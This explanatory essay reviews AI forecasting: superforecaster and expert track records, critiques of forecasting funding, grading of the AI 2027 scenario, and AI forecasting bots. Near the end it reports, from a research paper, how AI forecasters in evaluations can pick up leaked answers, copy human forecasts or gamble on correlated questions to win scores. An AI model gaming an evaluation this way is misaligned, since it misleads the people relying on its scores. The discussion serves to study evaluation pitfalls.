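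Sempere's explanation for his own misses probably applies to many other forecasters. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 10% a year and a half later, while doubling the score each time gives 32%. Doubling works better while scores are low, but it has to fail as they approach 100%.

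This comparison calls for some caution, because a forecast for December 2026 can be shown to be too low by October, but not too high until the year is over. Todd's $225 billion may yet prove too high. This difference in timing cannot explain the benchmark results, which passed his forecasts a year early. A bigger problem is that the measures are not independent. Better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together, so the four apparent mistakes may mostly be one mistake about the speed of progress.

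Superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts. LEAP asked panellists in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI will be by 2040. On its scale, 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters now expect an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

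They also give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2047 if that happens, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters in FRI's tournament gave 13% by 2070. The definitions and the panels differ, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Trusting those who have been right so far

Sempere's "Faustian bargain" would use results like these to decide whose long-term forecasts get more weight. A low-effort version would publish the probabilities that the best short-term forecasters in Metaculus's AI categories give on a few questions about AI and existential risk. Sempere thinks this would at least be easier to interpret than Metaculus's combined forecast.

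Weighting forecasters by accuracy changes their combined forecast only if the accurate ones hold different long-term views from the inaccurate ones. In the AI 2025 forecasting survey, people who expected AGI early scored about the same as people who expected it late. If half of a panel says 2030, the other half says 2060, and both halves score equally well, the weighting does not change the combined forecast.

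Todd's results suggest that 2026 may have separated the two camps, since those who expected fast progress generally came out ahead. An organiser who made the bargain now would probably move towards earlier dates. But the 2% example applies here too. Whether or not they have good reasons, people who always say "faster" do well when progress accelerates, just as people who always say "never" do well in quiet years.

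The long-term dates are not very stable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median AGI date on Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2033 by February 2026. A forecaster who expects to adopt an earlier date next year should adopt it now, so a long run of changes in one direction suggests that people have reacted too slowly. However, the Metaculus date moved two years later in the twelve months before February 2026.

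Several forecasters moved their forecasts much earlier in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

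The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many of these changes were overdue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. He also worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes an objection that also applies to the bargain. METR's estimate concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people with late dates could accept it, because they expect the slow step to be the next one, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that matches top experts at virtually everything. It could be slow, for instance, because data from other fields will be hard to collect. Short-term questions about benchmarks and research speed do not test how long that step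 will take, so a forecaster could get all of them right and still be decades off on the date that matters.

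## Whether AI forecasts are worth making

Sempere thinks that forecasts are worth most when someone commissions them for a particular decision, and that most AI forecasting lacks this connection.

### What a decision adds

In Sempere's startup example, the founder can use the chance of success to estimate how much money the company would bring in, compare that with staying in a job, and choose.

Some made-up numbers show what such a forecast is worth. Suppose founding the company means giving up $1 million in wages, and success would pay $10 million. On money alone, the founder should go ahead if the chance of success is above 10%. Their first guess is 8%, so without more research they keep the job. Now suppose careful research is equally likely to move their estimate to 12% or to 4%. Half the time they would found the company, with an expected gain of 0.12 × $10 million − $1 million = $200,000,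 so the research is worth $100,000 to them. If the research could only move the estimate to 7% or 9%, it would be worth nothing, because they would keep the job either way.

The first question in the Metaculus AI progress tournament asks how many papers on natural language processing will appear on the preprint site arXiv between January 2021 and January 2030. No answer would obviously change anyone's plans.

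Eli Lifland, Sempere's colleague at Samotsvety, had already made much the same complaint in *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, an essay Sempere gave feedback on. Lifland had seen organisations ask for forecasts and get little they could use. He guessed that the AI progress tournament would have no impact, partly because many of its questions amounted to extending a trend line. The possible successes he cited were COVID-19 forecasts for the city of El Paso and Virginia's health department, which both had decisions to make soon.

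Sempere would prefer forecasters to study a topic in depth and write a report that contains predictions. A reader can then see the reasons behind a prediction and adjust it if circumstances change. He says forecasters seldom work this way.

### The dispute over funding in 2026

Marcus Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, is much more critical of forecasting than Sempere. He was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he sees little sign that anyone has made demonstrably better decisions as a result. Other causes with the same supporters have gotten hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria.

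He also argues that if forecasts were very useful, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or to subsidies for markets on important questions. Instead, it has gone to platforms and tools. He thinks the funding continues because forecasting has become part of the movement's culture, as an enjoyable game that feels productive.

His total is a rough sum of figures from a funder's spreadsheets. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy on his list, replied that it had never received millions and earned most of its income from clients. But an error of a few million dollars would make little difference to his argument. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which also funds forecasting, thought it was too early to tell whether the work had been useful, but agreed that people had been more enthusiastic about it than the evidence justified.

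Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. One commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund, where forecasting projects will presumably compete with other work on AI.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive and co-founder, replied to Abramovitch in the comments. He says FRI's work has informed AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models, and that FRI has advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. He compares FRI to think tanks and to Our World in Data, whose influence is also spread out and hard to measure. Governments may soon spend billions on the economic effects of AI, and he thinks they should have a record of what different groups of experts predicted so they can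 see whom to trust.

Rosenberg finds that conditional policy forecasts are often the most helpful kind for decision-makers. For example, a panel might estimate the yearly risk of a major AI-assisted cyberattack at 3% without a certain safeguard and 1% with it. An official can then weigh the reduction of two percentage points against the safeguard's cost. Prediction markets are bad at producing such forecasts, so FRI pays experts and forecasters for them directly. Even then, nobody can ever score the forecast for the policy that is rejected.

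His best public example is a request for proposals on better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving told FRI that this contributed to its decision to launch the request, and cited the tournament in its public write-up. The example is real but modest, because the funder was already keen on forecasting and learned at least as much from how the forecasters disagreed as from any single probability.

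Rosenberg concedes that he has been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI capabilities. He also concedes that FRI's panels have too few people who expect transformative change for a fair comparison of the two views, and that forecasting research has had far less impact than he hoped. He thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, which is close to Sempere's preference.

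Sempere had taken a position between these two before the dispute began. In a discussion under Emrik (2022), *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, he said that forecasting improved his models of the world and that probabilities helped him discard bad models. He also said that Samotsvety's estimates of nuclear risk had affected some decisions. Together with his later complaint about AI tournaments, these comments suggest that forecasting can be worth funding, but that much of what funders paid for was the wrong kind. Neither Metaculus nor anyone else seems to have published a reply to his post.

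The best way to settle the matter would be an experiment that gives forecasts to some officials, chosen at random, and not to others. A researcher who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, commented on Abramovitch's post that she was planning such a trial. An easier test would be to have officials write down their plans before they see a forecast, and have someone independent check how often those plans changed. FRI could do this with confidential work and publish only the totals.

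Customers who pay with their own money are weaker evidence, because a company may buy a forecast to look careful. A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. When the Swift Centre mentioned its work for AI labs, Abramovitch replied that the work was probably harmful.

### When the true hypothesis is not on the list

Someone who accepts that tournaments are unproven over long periods could still argue that people should put probabilities on their beliefs and update them on evidence. There are good theoretical reasons for this, such as Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability to meet certain conditions of consistency.

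Sempere answers that this describes a perfect reasoner, which has unlimited memory and computing power and whose hypotheses include the true one. People can often manage without these, as they do in blackjack. He suspects that in AI the true hypothesis is usually missing. His example is the rise of large language models, which most observers failed to predict. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not foresee them or direct its safety work at them.

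A small example shows what goes wrong. An observer has two theories of AI progress, A and B, and gives each a probability of 50%. Then something happens that had a 2% chance if A is true and a 1% chance if B is true. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 67%

After five such surprises the observer is 97% sure of A, even though each was very unlikely under A. Suppose the observer had instead started with 1% on a third theory, C, under which each event had a 50% chance, and split the rest equally between A and B. Two surprises would have raised C to 91%. The rule works well once the observer has listed the right theory, but the observer has to come up with that theory some other way.

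Sempere still thinks it would be a mistake to give up on forecasting for this reason and turn to an alternative such as scenario planning, in which people write detailed stories about how the future might go. He says scenarios could be even worse, because their writers may assume even more strongly that they know what form events will take. The observer in the example can at least notice that both theories keep giving low probabilities to what happens, but people relying on a story without numbers may get no such warning.

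### AI 2027 as a test

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with numerical predictions. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading lab and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
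| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading lab's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading lab valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

From all the quantitative measures combined, they estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on pace, but they were grading their own writing and had a lot of room to be generous.

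Even the numerical comparison depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32, so AI would begin to take over all programming in late 2027 and become superintelligent by mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, which moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own forecasts for the full automation of coding were later still. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

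By November they had moved back to 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. In February, the related measure of how much AI speeds up software research had been behind the scenario. A year of careful grading was therefore a poor guide to what happened next on the scenario's most important measure.

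*AI 2027* partly answers Sempere's worry, because everyone could use its numbers to see where it was going wrong. But it describes a single path, and a reader can't tell from the story how likely each step is or what to expect if one fails. In the LessWrong discussion of Abramovitch's post, Lifland says such work is valuable mainly for things like new ways of thinking about the problem. He finds this work more exciting than tournament forecasting, which he expects to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer.

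Abramovitch fears that *AI 2027* will make people who worry about AI look like the boy who cried wolf. The scenario claims that a robot economy will fill large parts of the oceans by early 2030. He would bet against this even if it only had to fill 20% of the oceans by the end of 2032. Lifland put the chance of that at about a third.

### Sempere's other two strategies

Sempere's second strategy is to write down rival hypotheses about AI, assign them probabilities and revise these as evidence arrives. When a new hypothesis turns up, the forecaster adds it to the list and works out how well it would have done. The forecaster can also add the worldviews of prominent commentators, expressed as specific probabilities, so that people know whom to listen to less. Tetlock once received a grant to turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers, but Sempere could not find out what became of the project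 and suspects that it never happened.

Sempere hopes this would let people anticipate some developments six months to two years earlier than they otherwise would. The AI Futures Project comes close to following the strategy, with mixed results. Less than three months before the November update, its model implied a chance of under 4% that in November AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive in the group. The group got no advance notice from the model of the most important development of the year.

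They responded much as Sempere recommends. They kept only the runs of the model that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for an AI able to replace the best human researchers. They compared this with simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and listed possible reasons the model had been wrong. Keeping only the matching runs is a proper Bayesian update, but those runs come from the edge of what they had thought plausible. If the model leaves something out, the runs may match the new estimate for the wrong reasons.

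The third strategy is to build a stronger kind of forecasting for decisions named in advance. Sempere advises an imaginary billionaire to admit that the right tools do not exist yet and to pay someone to develop them. FRI's work on safeguards is a step in this direction, as is the work of the Swift Centre, which says it is advising a British minister's team on a central policy.

The Founders Pledge staff member had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone he spoke to saw good forecasts as something like a side effect. They cared more about the work of producing them, such as breaking an argument into steps and finding out exactly where colleagues disagreed. He knew of no important institution that would respond differently to a forecast of 63% than to one of 65%. If he is right, a funder following this strategy should spend less on making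 forecasts slightly more accurate and more on getting organisations to use them.

Lifland suggests finding better questions by looking for the earliest events on which someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 and someone who expects it after 2100 disagree. Forecasters can then work on those questions, and a funder can use the answers to decide which view to plan around.

### Forecasts made by AI

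Many of Sempere's complaints stem from the cost of good forecasters' time, and AI systems have made forecasts much cheaper. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described asking FutureSearch's forecasting system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of human superforecasters for such a question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

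Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. At that price, a policy researcher could ask exactly the question they care about instead of looking for something similar on a public platform. He also points out that AI won't get bored of producing the huge numbers of conditional forecasts needed to find out what people really disagree about.

Metaculus has compared AI systems with its community and its professional forecasters on the same live questions every quarter since 2024. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, the professionals won every quarter by a large margin and were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten estimated that by July the best specialised systems scored about 31 on a scale where the top professionals scored 36. The bots were gaining 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would catch up around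 the start of 2027. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and a bot came third. A single result is weak evidence, though, because the same bot was in 40th place partway through the summer contest.

Many of the stronger claims rest on backtests, in which researchers ask an AI about events that have already happened and try to hide the answers from it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain how the answers get through:

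- The choice of question can give the answer away. Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses an old question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and includes only questions that have already been settled. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer has to be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had flaws of this kind, and at least 10% in another.
- Search engines do not reliably hide later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 brings up American politics, although the date only gained that association in 2021.
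- A model may know about events after its official cutoff date.

Live contests avoid these leaks, but a bot that can search the web may still find human forecasts and copy them. Paleka and colleagues also describe how a bot can gamble. If twenty questions all depend on an evenly balanced election, a bot that answers as if one candidate is certain to win has a 50% chance of an excellent score, which an honest forecaster has almost no chance of matching.

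The greater accuracy of AI forecasts may matter less than their lower price. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers a prediction market at 50% on an event that will happen. By its rough estimates, the best AI could do is move the market to between 54% and 62%. A change that small would reverse a decision only if it was already close, as with the founder who needed 10% and had 8%.

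Like the human superforecasters, these systems have earned their reputation on short-term questions. The blog's author also asked two of them how likely the US and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centres. His movement had recently put much of its money and energy into bringing one about. The systems put the chances at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside their strengths, and did not give up on the treaty.
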